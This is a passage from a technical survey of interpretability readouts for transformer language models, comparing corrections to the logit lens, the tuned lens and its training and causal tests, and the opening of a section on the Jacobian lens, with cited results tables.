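Centring the unembedding, by subtracting the mean row from every row, does not affect the probabilities. But it matters if one then scales every row to length 1 to remove the advantage of tokens with long rows. In GPT-2, Yamagiwa and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.518 between a token's row and the mean row. When they scaled the rows without centring them, the scores that tokens receive from the normalization bias, which reflect token frequency, became almost uncorrelated with the original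 scores. The correlation stayed strong when they centred the rows first, so they use centred and scaled rows to list the top tokens of attention heads. This readout fails the last-layer test because it compares only directions, while the model's logits also depend on row length.

### Standardizing each coordinate

Standardization goes further than subtracting the mean. It also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across tokens:

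$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Afterwards every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so no rogue dimension can dominate. (Here $\sigma_i$ describes one coordinate across many tokens, whereas the scale in the final normalization describes one state across its coordinates.)

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether this makes similarities more meaningful. They took 4,577 word pairs from four datasets of human similarity ratings and represented each word by its average hidden state over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. For each layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, they computed the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings.

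| Processing | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Standardization | Best overall; better than the original states except in early layers of BERT |
| Subtracting the mean only | Better in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Subtracting the mean and removing the top 7 principal components | Generally better, but still poor in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
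| Replacing each value by its rank within the state | Better in all layers of all models, but often less so than the methods above |

Mean subtraction failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because their rogue dimensions have an extremely high variance as well as a large mean. After subtraction, one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked similar. For RoBERTa, removing only the first component worked better than removing seven. In GPT-2's final layer, removing components didn't help much, regardless of how many were removed.

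After standardization, the later layers matched human judgments at least as well as the middle layers did. The final layers still contain information about word meaning, but the rogue dimensions had hidden it, so earlier studies concluded that it was lost.

Better similarities do not imply better vocabulary readouts, because the unembedding was trained on coordinates at their original scales. Passing standardized states through the effective output matrix gives coordinate $i$ the weight $\gamma_i/\sigma_i$ instead of $\gamma_i$. Suppose that a final state deviates from the mean by 2 in the coordinate that raises token A's logit and by 1 in the coordinate that raises token B's, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. With all gains equal to 1, this deviation favours A, but after standardization the values are 0.5 and 1, which favour B. The standardized values show that the second coordinate is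 more unusual for this state, which is different from what the model predicts.

The similarity test also averages a word over hundreds of sentences, which removes most of the context that a next-token readout depends on. Rogue dimensions affect the test in much the same way whether or not they affect the model's output. In GPT-2, the final gain and unembedding already protect the token ranking from the dominant coordinates.

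Restoring the final layer's statistics after standardizing would pass the last-layer test:

$$C_\ell(h)_i = \mu_{L,i} + \sigma_{L,i}\,\frac{h_i - \mu_{\ell,i}}{\sigma_{\ell,i}}.$$

Standardization gives each coordinate the mean and spread that the unembedding was trained on. But it cannot undo a rotation or any other mixing of coordinates between layers, and it amplifies noise in coordinates that vary much less at layer $\ell$ than at the final layer.

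### Removing outlier coordinates

Setting outlier coordinates to zero has different effects before and after the division by the scale. With $h_R$ for the state without its outliers, and leaving the bias aside, the logits are

$$\text{before: } \frac{u_v\cdot h_R}{s(h_R)}, \qquad \text{after: } \frac{u_v\cdot h_R}{s(h)}.$$

Both versions remove the outliers' token scores, but only the first also reverses the shrinkage of the other coordinates' logits. Replacing an outlier with its average value instead of zero keeps any constant contribution it makes and removes only its variation.

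Whether removing outlier dimensions passes the last-layer test depends on the model. In GPT-2 and OPT-13B, the outliers barely affect the output, so removing them nearly passes. In Pythia-12B, removing them clearly fails, because the last-layer outliers supply much of the model's tendency to predict common words.

Massive activations are a better target to remove. The last layers cancel them, so removing only the excess in those coordinates would make middle layers more readable and leave the final readout almost unchanged. But the benefit would be small because these values occur at only a few positions. There is also little to read at the first position, where the state hardly depends on the text.

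### Removing directions of the unembedding

Outliers need not line up with single coordinates, so researchers also remove whole singular directions of the unembedding. If the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ directions with the largest singular values, the projection

$$P_k = I - V_kV_k^\top$$

removes them from a vector. The most strongly amplified direction tends to encode token frequency, so removing it should bring less common tokens to the top.

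Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, compared $k = 0$, 1, 4 and 8. They read the output vectors $v$ of MLP neurons with

$$z^{(k)} = W_U\,P_k\,\big(\gamma\odot(v-\bar v\mathbf 1)\big),$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean of the vector's coordinates. The projection comes after the gain because $V_k$ belongs to $W_U$. Someone who has folded the gain into the unembedding would obtain different directions.

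One study trained language models of three sizes and selected the 16 neurons in each layer whose input and output vectors have the largest dot product in magnitude. For most of these neurons, the dot product is negative, so the output opposes the input that activates the neuron. For the 405-million-parameter model, this gave 1,152 neurons from 24 layers and three training runs. When no directions were removed, the tokens that these neurons promote had a median frequency rank of 9,249, versus 11,033 to 12,159 for three comparison groups. A lower rank means a more common token.

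Removing leading directions narrowed this gap, so part of the apparent preference for common tokens came from those directions. At $k=1$, the vectors typically kept at least 99.9% of their length, so the gap did not narrow simply because they had lost most of their content. The removed part could still be up to about 4.5% as long as the original vector, because the squares of the removed and remaining lengths add up to the square of the original length. The unembedding also amplifies the removed part more than any other.

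However, the removed scores reflect a real effect, because a neuron that writes along the leading direction does raise the scores of common tokens in the output. A readout with $k=1$ or more shows what else the neuron promotes, but it fails the last-layer test because it leaves this effect out. The pattern also varies with model size. In the smallest model, with 29 million parameters, the selected neurons promoted rarer tokens than two of the three comparison groups did, even before any directions were removed.

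Whatever the value of $k$, projecting a neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary misses the effects it has through later layers. When Oh and colleagues measured the neurons' effects on actual predictions, only one in twelve shifted the logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two tokens, and five in six of these were in the last quarter of the layers. Most other neurons act mainly through later layers. One neuron's output vector projects to "them", "the" and "a", which gives no hint that the neuron responds to words such as "algae" and "hemoglobin".

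In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a related method that removes the directions with the largest and smallest singular values from vectors that summarize whole texts for search and comparison. They first constructed a hidden state whose logits match the logarithms of token frequencies, then removed one direction at a time. Removing the directions with the largest and smallest singular values changed the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens the most. The logits of rare and randomly chosen tokens were much less sensitive.

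Their filter keeps only the middle range and improved results on a standard text-embedding benchmark by up to 14.1%. Like standardization, it improves comparisons between texts, where the preference for common words is a nuisance, but in a next-token readout that preference is part of the prediction.

Singular values are a poor guide to which directions a lens can do without. Xu removed the 5, 10 or 20% of directions with the smallest singular values from the unembeddings of ten models. In almost every model, this changed the logits less than removing random directions did, but it increased the loss more in all ten. When Xu instead removed the directions with the smallest average effect on the predicted probabilities, the loss rose less than with random removal in all ten models at the 10 and 20% levels.

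The smallest directions also contain the output of entropy neurons, which lower the model's confidence by enlarging the scale. Removing these directions before the division makes a last-layer readout more confident than the model. A filtered lens would also discard this weakly read part of the state, which *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses, at positions after the first, to study how much a model relies on its context.

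Cancedda's filtering of the running model disrupted attention sinks. Removing directions for a readout cannot cause this damage, because a lens changes only a copy of the state.

### Readout scaling and sparse features

Instead of removing directions, one can equalize how strongly the readout weights them. Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied this in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* for sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each state from a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that these directions, called features, correspond to separate concepts. The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on which errors its training penalizes most.

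Let the readout matrix, centred over the outputs, be $W_c = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the singular values. (Xiao and Wilson call these gains, but they are not the gain $\gamma$.) For hidden states with mean $\mu$, the rescaled coordinates and the centred logits $\ell$ are

$$r = UV^\top(h-\mu), \qquad \ell = U\Sigma U^\top r + \text{constant}.$$

If we omit directions with a singular value of zero, we can convert $r$ into $\ell$ and back without loss, so the two contain the same information about the output. But if the readout amplifies one direction 100 times as much as another, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much squared error in the logits as an equal error along the second, while in $r$ both add the same amount. An autoencoder trained on logits therefore mainly reduces error along the strongly amplified direction.

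Xiao and Wilson tested the consequences on artificial data with known features. They scored recovery by the average cosine similarity between matched pairs of learned and true directions. When the largest singular value was 100 times the smallest, recovery was 0.506 when they trained on logits and 0.913 when they trained on $r$.

But this result depends on where the features are sparse. In a second experiment with the same ratio of 100, they varied how they generated the data:

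| Features generated | Recovery from logits | Recovery from $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the readout's scaling | 0.503 | 0.836 |
| After the readout's scaling | 0.836 | 0.482 |

Neither set of coordinates is better in general. Training works best in coordinates where each data point combines only a few features, and the unembedding alone is not enough to identify them.

In real models the true features are unknown, so Xiao and Wilson measured reconstruction instead. They used three language models with 360 to 600 million parameters, three text datasets and two levels of sparsity, which gives 18 settings. Training on $r$ reconstructed the unscaled states better in all 18, but training on logits reconstructed the logits better in 17. For SmolLM2 on a dataset of emotional texts, the explained share of the variance in the unscaled states was:

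| Training coordinates | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.640 |
| Ordinary hidden states | 0.639 |
| Logits | 0.543 |
| Standardized coordinates | 0.477 |
| Whitened coordinates | 0.216 |

Whitening removes correlations between coordinates as well as differences in variance. The first two rows agree closely because these readouts have no zero singular values, so $r$ is just a rotation of the centred hidden state. Someone who already trains on hidden states gains almost nothing from the rescaling. Better reconstruction also did not make the features more useful for recognizing the texts' labels. A single unlearned coordinate, chosen using labelled texts, did better than the learned features in all 18 settings.

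The rescaling passes the last-layer test only if one multiplies $r$ by $U\Sigma U^\top$ and restores the constant before reading tokens. Reading tokens directly from $r$ would weight all singular directions equally, unlike the model. An autoencoder with imperfect reconstruction would also fail the exact test in any coordinates.

### The corrections compared

The last column assumes that the rest of the final normalization is in place:

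| Correction | Repairs | Discards or adds | Matches the model at the last layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project with the gain | Readouts that omit it | Amplifies coordinates whose meaning differs in earlier layers | Yes |
| Subtract the layer mean | Token scores shared by all positions | Discards shared predictions; inflates confidence | No |
| Replace it with the final mean | Mismatch between the two means | Adds the average later update | Yes |
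| Scale token rows to length 1 | Advantage of tokens with long rows | Discards part of each logit | No |
| Standardize coordinates | Similarities dominated by rogue dimensions | Replaces the learned weights | Only with the final mean and spread restored |
| Remove outlier coordinates | Shrinkage and the outliers' own scores | Often discards a preference for common words | Nearly, in some models |
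| Remove the largest output directions | Lists full of common tokens | Discards real effects on the logits | No |
| Remove the smallest output directions | Shrinkage by weakly read directions | Discards distinctions between leading candidates | No |
| Equalize singular values | Neglect of weakly read directions in feature learning | Gives strongly read directions less weight | Only after mapping back |

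## The tuned lens: a trained map for each layer

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It learns a separate map for each layer from data, so it can undo a rotation between layers, which corrections based on means and spreads cannot do. The tuned lens applies this map to the hidden state before the final normalization and the unembedding convert it into token scores. This makes readouts from early and middle layers much more similar to the model's output. But because the map learns to imitate that output, it may also supply answers that the layer has not yet computed.

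### An offset, then a matrix

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' updates to zero. Belrose and colleagues first replace that zero with a learned vector $b_\ell$, the offset:

$$W_U\,N(h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Its natural value is the average of those updates, $m_L - m_\ell$, which gives the mean replacement described in the previous section. Training may produce a different value that predicts the output better.

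An offset moves all states by the same amount, so it cannot help when a layer stores information in different coordinates from the last layer. Suppose a middle layer swaps the first two coordinates of the running example. A state that should be $(2,1,1,0)$ is then $(1,2,1,0)$, and the lens ranks B above A. For a state that favours B, the lens makes the opposite mistake, and no single offset corrects both. The second step therefore adds a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

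$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

In the example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates back corrects every state. Belrose and colleagues call the matrix and offset together a translator.

The final normalization still acts after the map, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, prints the formula without it. Written out, the logits are

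$$z_v = \frac{u_v\cdot(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)}{s(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)} + w_v\cdot\beta.$$

Normalization now divides by the scale of the mapped state, so the map can remove an outlier before it shrinks the other coordinates. For the state $(2,1,1,100)$, the logits of A and B were 0.04 and 0.02. A matrix that keeps the first three coordinates and sets the fourth to zero restores them to 1.63 and 0.82. The map can also lower confidence by adding a constant vector in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, much as entropy neurons do. However, multiplying $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ by the same positive number doesn't change the logits, and every readout still lies on the ellipse of possible logits.

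The table shows which differences between a layer and the last one each part can correct:

| Difference from the last layer | Offset | One factor per coordinate | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | No | No |
| Spread of single coordinates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation or other mixing of coordinates | No | No | Yes |
| Extreme values at a few positions | No | Only by shrinking that coordinate everywhere | Only by shrinking that direction everywhere |
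| Later updates that depend on the context | No | Partly | Partly |

The last row is the source of the main objection to the tuned lens, because those updates are the model's remaining computation.

### Training the translators

Belrose and colleagues train each translator so that its readout $q_\ell$ matches the model's final distribution $p$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big].$$

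The model itself stays fixed. The training uses no correct answers, only the model's own predictions, a procedure known as distillation.

Each translator starts with the identity matrix and an offset of zero, so an untrained tuned lens is a logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of language models that process images, writes the map as $h + Wh + b$, with $W$ starting at zero, so weight decay pulls the map toward the logit lens. At the last layer, the identity is the best solution, so the tuned lens can pass the last-layer test.

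Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in total. A machine with eight A40 GPUs trains the translators for all layers of a model in under an hour. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used 100 million tokens and about eight hours on a single consumer GPU per model. On Pythia-2.8B, the accuracy of Billa's lens across layers closely followed that of a published tuned lens, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

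One could instead train a new unembedding for each layer, but in Pythia 12B each would have about 260 million parameters, compared with about 26 million for a translator. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings needed considerably more training and often ended with worse perplexity.

### Lower perplexity and token bias

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. Its perplexity was much lower than the logit lens's and varied less between separately trained models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, where they kept the last transformer layer in both lenses, the tuned lens also had far less token bias. They tried both lenses on BLOOM 560M with and without that layer, and the tuned lens had lower perplexity in both cases.

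The lower bias partly follows from the objective. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the logits is $q_\ell - p$. If the scale were constant, the best offset would therefore satisfy

$$\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_U^\top(\bar q_\ell - \bar p) = 0,$$

where the bars denote averages over the training text. This sets $d$ weighted sums of the average errors to zero. It cannot eliminate all the errors, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the state has coordinates, but a fixed preference for the wrong tokens is the kind of error an offset can correct. Low bias therefore shows that training worked, not that the readout describes the layer correctly.

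### Using a translator on another layer or model

If neighbouring layers store information in similar ways, a translator trained on one should work on the next. Belrose and colleagues applied each translator of Pythia 12B to other layers and measured the increase in cross-entropy loss, which was small for nearby layers and larger for distant ones. The loss also increased less when the layers' covariance matrices were more similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This supports their explanation that the logit lens fails partly because the representation drifts from layer to layer.

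The covariance measure is symmetric, but translators from layers with the two outlier coordinates did worse on layers without them than translators applied in the other direction. This may be because a large, nearly constant coordinate can act as a second offset. If the coordinate is always near 100, a matrix entry of 0.05 adds about 5 to another coordinate at every position. On a layer without the outlier, that contribution disappears.

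Translators also transfer to fine-tuned models. Belrose and colleagues trained one set on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They used the LLaMA translators with Vicuna's unembedding. On general text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with Vicuna's own translators, and on conversations there was no significant difference. Someone comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can therefore use the same translators for both, which rules out separately trained translators as a source of differences between the readouts.

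### Causal tests

A trained map could predict the output from features that the model itself does not use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affect the lens and removed them from the running model. For a unit vector $v$ and a function $f$ that returns a prediction, they define the influence of $v$ as

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(h + v\,v^\top(\bar h - h))\big)\big].$$

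The second argument contains the state with its component along $v$ set to its average, which keeps any constant the model relies on. The method first finds the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model's output was 0.89. No direction had a strong influence on the lens but a weak one on the model. The model was sensitive to more directions than the lens was, since removing any direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

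A second test checked whether the lens's and the model's outputs change in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions and replaced a state's components along them with those from a different text. They compared the resulting changes in the two sets of log-probabilities, giving likely tokens more weight. The changes agreed more in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

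These tests are evidence that, at least in two small models, the tuned lens relies on features that the model also uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the tuned lens correlational, which is true of a single readout but overlooks this evidence. However, the tests do not show that the layer has already computed the tokens that the lens lists. The lens could read a direction that the model also uses and derive from it a token that the model computes only several layers later.

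### Results from 2026

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, compared the two lenses in GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens. The table shows how often the top token was the correct next token, with the layers numbered from 0 to 11:

| Readout after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Layer 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
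| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

In the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, the tuned lens is one to two layers ahead of the logit lens. After the first layer, both improve fastest in layers 7 to 9, so the choice of lens changes the level of the curve more than its shape.

In other models, the timing changes more. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* traces how a model completes "best" with "worst". The process appears only in layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but starts to appear six layers earlier with a trained lens. The paper attributes this difference to the middle layers storing the information in a rotated form. The earlier onset could also occur if the trained lens inferred the answer from the input before the model had computed it.

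*Surrogate Fidelity* found no substantial change in its results when it replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses, though it used only one training run and a few layers. In *LatentLens*, the tuned lens raised the interpretability score at image-patch positions from 7.1% to 8.9% in one pair of language and image models and lowered it in the other three. The paper's own method scored 62.3% on the pair that improved. The tuned lens probably did not help with images because the model does not have to predict a word at those positions, so its final output there is a poor training target.

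Billa tested whether lenses can find the best layer for a steering vector. For each type of prompt, Billa chose the layer where the lens gave the most correct answers, added the steering vector there and measured the change in the target word's probability. The table gives this change for Gemma-2-2B as a share of the change at the best layer:

| Prompts | Layer from the logit lens | Layer from the tuned lens |
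|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequences | 100% | 47% |
| Word forms | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

Billa's result shows that a trained map can read the answer from a layer where adding the answer's direction doesn't work. But Billa's claim that the logit lens measures exactly what steering uses is too strong, because a steering vector also passes through the remaining layers.

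Another of Billa's results suggests that a translator can hide a software error. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens was correct on only 0.2% of the geography prompts, compared with 57.6% for the tuned lens. Billa attributes this to a normalization mismatch, but a correctly implemented logit lens cannot have one at the last layer. A more likely cause is a mistake, such as normalizing the last state twice, that the translator learned to compensate for. It is therefore safer to run the last-layer test on the logit lens before training translators.

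### Predicting the answer before the model computes it

If the lens could be any function of the hidden state, the one that minimizes the training objective would be

$$q^*(v \mid h) = \mathbb{E}[\,p_v \mid h\,],$$

the average of the model's final predictions over all contexts that produce the state $h$. Such a lens would carry out as much of the remaining computation as possible. The objective rewards it for giving the final answer, even if the layer contains only the information needed to work that answer out.

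Restricting the lens to an affine map limits this, but such a map can still add up evidence. Suppose a state has one direction for "the answer is a colour" and another for "the question is about Mars", and the model combines the two only in later layers. After training, the map might add 2 to the logits of "red" and "blue" for the first direction, and 2 to the logits of "red" and "two" for the second (Mars has two moons). "Red" then gets 4 and the other two words get 2 each. Ignoring the division by the scale, "red" receives 79% of the probability shared by the three words, although the model has not yet retrieved the colour of Mars.

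*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where Mars is an intermediate step to the answer "red", the tuned lens put "red" first from layer 38 onward. "Mars" appeared in some of its readouts, at lower ranks. The logit lens gave fragments before layer 58 and then showed both "Mars" and "red". On a prompt containing a protein sequence, the tuned lens gave the next letter, and on a poem it gave whitespace.

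They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, so their larger test is better evidence. It used six sets of prompts for which the model must compute a known intermediate concept that is in neither the input nor the predicted output. They counted how often the concept appeared among each lens's top tokens at any layer. The tuned lens did worse than both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The concept almost never appeared among its top tokens on two of the sets, where they read the state at a full stop or a line break and the next token reveals little about the concept.

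The tuned lens was nevertheless the best of the three at predicting the model's output at every depth. Ranking the lenses by agreement with the output would therefore put the tuned lens first, even though it found the fewest intermediate concepts. But the test for intermediate concepts covers only those that a single token can name. It also counts a concept as missing when a strong prediction pushes it down the list, even if the lens still ranks it fairly high.

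Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in roughly the first third of the layers, which is a simpler explanation for its advantage there. In these layers, the token directions of the tuned and logit lenses had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and the two lenses gave almost the same readouts once the researchers removed the learned offset.

This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a readout of $h + b$ still depends on $h$ unless $b$ is much larger than $h$. A direct test would be to check whether the readouts are the same at all positions. In Balogh's table, the tuned lens is right 9.0% of the time after GPT-2 Small's first layer. Always guessing the most common token would probably be right only about 5 or 6% of the time, so that lens seems to use its input.

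### How far the replies go

Belrose and colleagues argue that training the lens on the model's output removes the incentive to learn information the model does not have. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) goes further, stating that the lens cannot learn information the model has not computed. This argument is a good reply to the concern that a probe might learn facts from labelled answers. But the model computes its output in its last layer, so the lens may still learn information that an earlier layer does not yet have.

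The same paper provides some evidence that tuned lenses do more than copy the output. Models from the Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families processed sequences from a random process with known probabilities. The tuned-lens readouts came closest to the true probabilities in early to middle layers, even though the lenses were trained to match the final output. Billa's tuned lens answered 69.8% of the geography prompts correctly at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 60.1% for the model itself. The middle layers may contain a better prediction that later layers make worse. But a simple map could also outperform its target by averaging out the target's errors, so these results do not settle the question.

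The limited capacity of an affine map is a better argument that the lens isn't doing its own inference. The map cannot compute how the effect of one feature depends on another, except where adding up scores happens to give the right answer, as in the Mars example. However, with millions of parameters per layer, it can learn many such shortcuts.

The causal tests show that the lens reads directions that matter to the model's output in general, but not that a particular token's direction has the meaning the lens gives it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on questions with several steps by removing the lens direction for the intermediate concept from the residual stream. Removing the tuned lens's direction affected the output about as much as removing the logit lens's, and about half as much as removing the Jacobian lens's. Showing that a layer has already computed an answer therefore requires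 intervening on that answer at that layer.

### Meaningful token lists from random vectors

A translator can also make a meaningless vector look meaningful. Belrose and colleagues also ran their test of weight vectors from a small Pythia model with the tuned lens. A higher score means that a vector's top tokens are more alike, and the shuffled matrices serve as a control:

| Vectors | Logit lens, real | Logit lens, shuffled | Tuned lens, real | Tuned lens, shuffled |
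|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of the MLP output matrix | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| Columns of the MLP input matrix | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| Right singular vectors, attention output-value matrix | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.167 | 0.116 |

Shuffled MLP output matrices scored almost twice as high with the tuned lens as the real ones did with the logit lens. The score therefore means little without the shuffled control, as Belrose and colleagues point out. They also say the gap between real and shuffled matrices is consistently larger with the tuned lens, but their figures show this for only five of the eight kinds of vector they tested. The gap is slightly smaller with the tuned lens for the rows of the MLP output matrix. In preliminary tests, the benefit of the tuned lens was much smaller in larger models.

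The offset is a likely cause of the high scores for shuffled matrices. The translator adds $b_\ell$ to every vector, so if the vector is short, the tokens promoted by the offset dominate the list. Like the normalization bias, the offset cancels when one compares the readouts of a state with and without an added vector. It is therefore better to read weight vectors and steering vectors using only the matrix, followed by the gain and the unembedding.

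### Dependence on the training text

The objective averages over a particular collection of texts, and a different collection can produce a different map. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, trained lenses on English, Chinese or German web texts and applied them to identical hidden states. They tested Jacobian lenses and ridge translators. The latter are related to the tuned lens but use ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The table shows how often two lenses ranked different tokens first on the same 80 or 90 prompts, with 100 training texts per lens:

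| Model and lenses | Earliest tested layer | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ridge, English and Chinese | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Jacobian, English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Jacobian, English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian, English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian, two English sets | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
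| Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian, two Chinese sets | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The last two rows show that a new sample of texts in the same language changes little, so language explains most of the disagreement between the Ministral lenses. The ridge translators have no such control, and with only 100 texts, some of their disagreement could be sampling error. Belrose and colleagues trained on far more text, so a full tuned lens may be more stable.

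Sometimes the two lenses give the same answer in different languages. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English Jacobian lens gave "London" and the Chinese one gave the same name in Chinese. To find such cases, He and colleagues split each token's score into contributions from features that several tokens can share. At the second tested layer in Qwen, where the ridge translators gave different top tokens for 94% of prompts, the same feature contributed most to both scores for 40% of prompts. At the earliest layer, this was true for only 11% of prompts, so the answers there usually differed in more than language.

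Researchers have used readouts to ask whether multilingual models think in English. A lens trained only on English text can learn to output the English word "London" for any mention of the city, whatever language the model is working in, so English tokens from such a lens are weak evidence about that language. The successful transfer from LLaMA to Vicuna does not address this problem, because both sets of translators were trained on the same text collection.

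### The diagonal tuned lens

A diagonal tuned lens has only one factor and one offset per coordinate. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, writes it as

$$T_\ell(h) = (\mathbf 1 + \delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell,$$

with $\delta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ starting at zero. The final normalization and the unembedding follow as usual. For Llama-3.1-8B, this takes 8,192 numbers per layer, compared with about 16.8 million for a full matrix. It can correct a wrong mean and coordinates with too much or too little spread, including outliers. It cannot move information from one coordinate to another, so it cannot undo a rotation, and it has much less capacity to infer the answer.

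Comparing the diagonal lens with the full tuned lens helps show why the logit lens fails at a particular layer. If the diagonal lens improves the readout as much as the full lens does, the problem was mostly in the means and sizes of the coordinates, which is where errors from the final normalization arise. If only the full lens improves the readout, either the information is in other coordinates or the full lens is computing the answer itself. The comparison requires training both lenses on the same text with the same objective.

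Nadaf used a different objective, the squared distance between the mapped state and the final state, $\|T_\ell(h_\ell) - h_L\|^2$. This has an exact solution. Let $\rho_i$ be the correlation between coordinate $i$ at layer $\ell$ and the same coordinate at the last layer. With the means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ of the two layers, the best map is

$$T_\ell(h)_i = \mu_{L,i} + \rho_i\,\sigma_{L,i}\,\frac{h_i - \mu_{\ell,i}}{\sigma_{\ell,i}}.$$

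Without the factor $\rho_i$, this would be the standardization formula that restores the final layer's statistics. The factor shrinks coordinates that do not predict their own final values. A complete rotation could bring all the correlations near zero, and the lens would then give nearly the same readout for every state.

This may help explain the odd result that larger corrections went with worse readouts across 100 combinations of model and layer (a correlation of −0.48). Nadaf suggests that squared error favours the directions with the most variance, which mostly carry information about syntax and position instead of the answer.

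The correction reduced the squared error by 24.9% on average in Mistral, 10.8% in Llama and 2.8% in Gemma 2. Nadaf concludes that Gemma's middle layers already store information in almost the same way as the last layer, but the error can also change little when the two layers' states are unrelated. Suppose both states have zero mean, the coordinates of one are uncorrelated with those of the other, and the earlier state is a fifth as long as the final one. In units of the final state's squared length, the unmapped state has an expected squared error of $1 + 0.04$. The best diagonal map, which outputs zero, has an error of 1, a reduction of only 3.8%.

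Nadaf also tried the diagonal lens on 14 cases where the logit lens failed to find the correct answer, and it recovered the answer in only one (a later section discusses these cases). Simple errors of scale and offset are therefore unlikely to have caused the other 13 failures, but a rotation could have, as Nadaf suggests.

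## The Jacobian lens: an averaged derivative for each layer

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens multiplies each hidden state by a matrix before the final normalization, but it computes the matrix from derivatives instead of training it to match the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the method in July 2026. It measures how a small change to a middle-layer state affects the final-layer states at the same and later positions, then averages these effects over many texts. The final normalization still acts on the result, so several of its distortions remain.

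### From derivatives to a readout

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For prompts $x$ and positions $t$, the lens averages the Jacobians between a state and the final states that it can influence:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,N(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

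(The paper writes an average over $t'$ where the reference code has a sum. For prompts of equal length, averaging over all pairs of positions changes $J_\ell$ only by a constant factor, which the final normalization removes.)

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text. Each prompt takes one forward pass and $d$ backward passes, one for each coordinate of the final state. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) followed the reference procedure with prompts of up to 128 tokens. That procedure leaves out the first 16 positions, where attention sinks have unusual states, and the last position. It computes derivatives of the final hidden state before the final normalization.

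For a model whose stream is a plain sum, the matrix has two parts:

$$J_\ell = I + \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\frac{\partial F_{k,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big],$$

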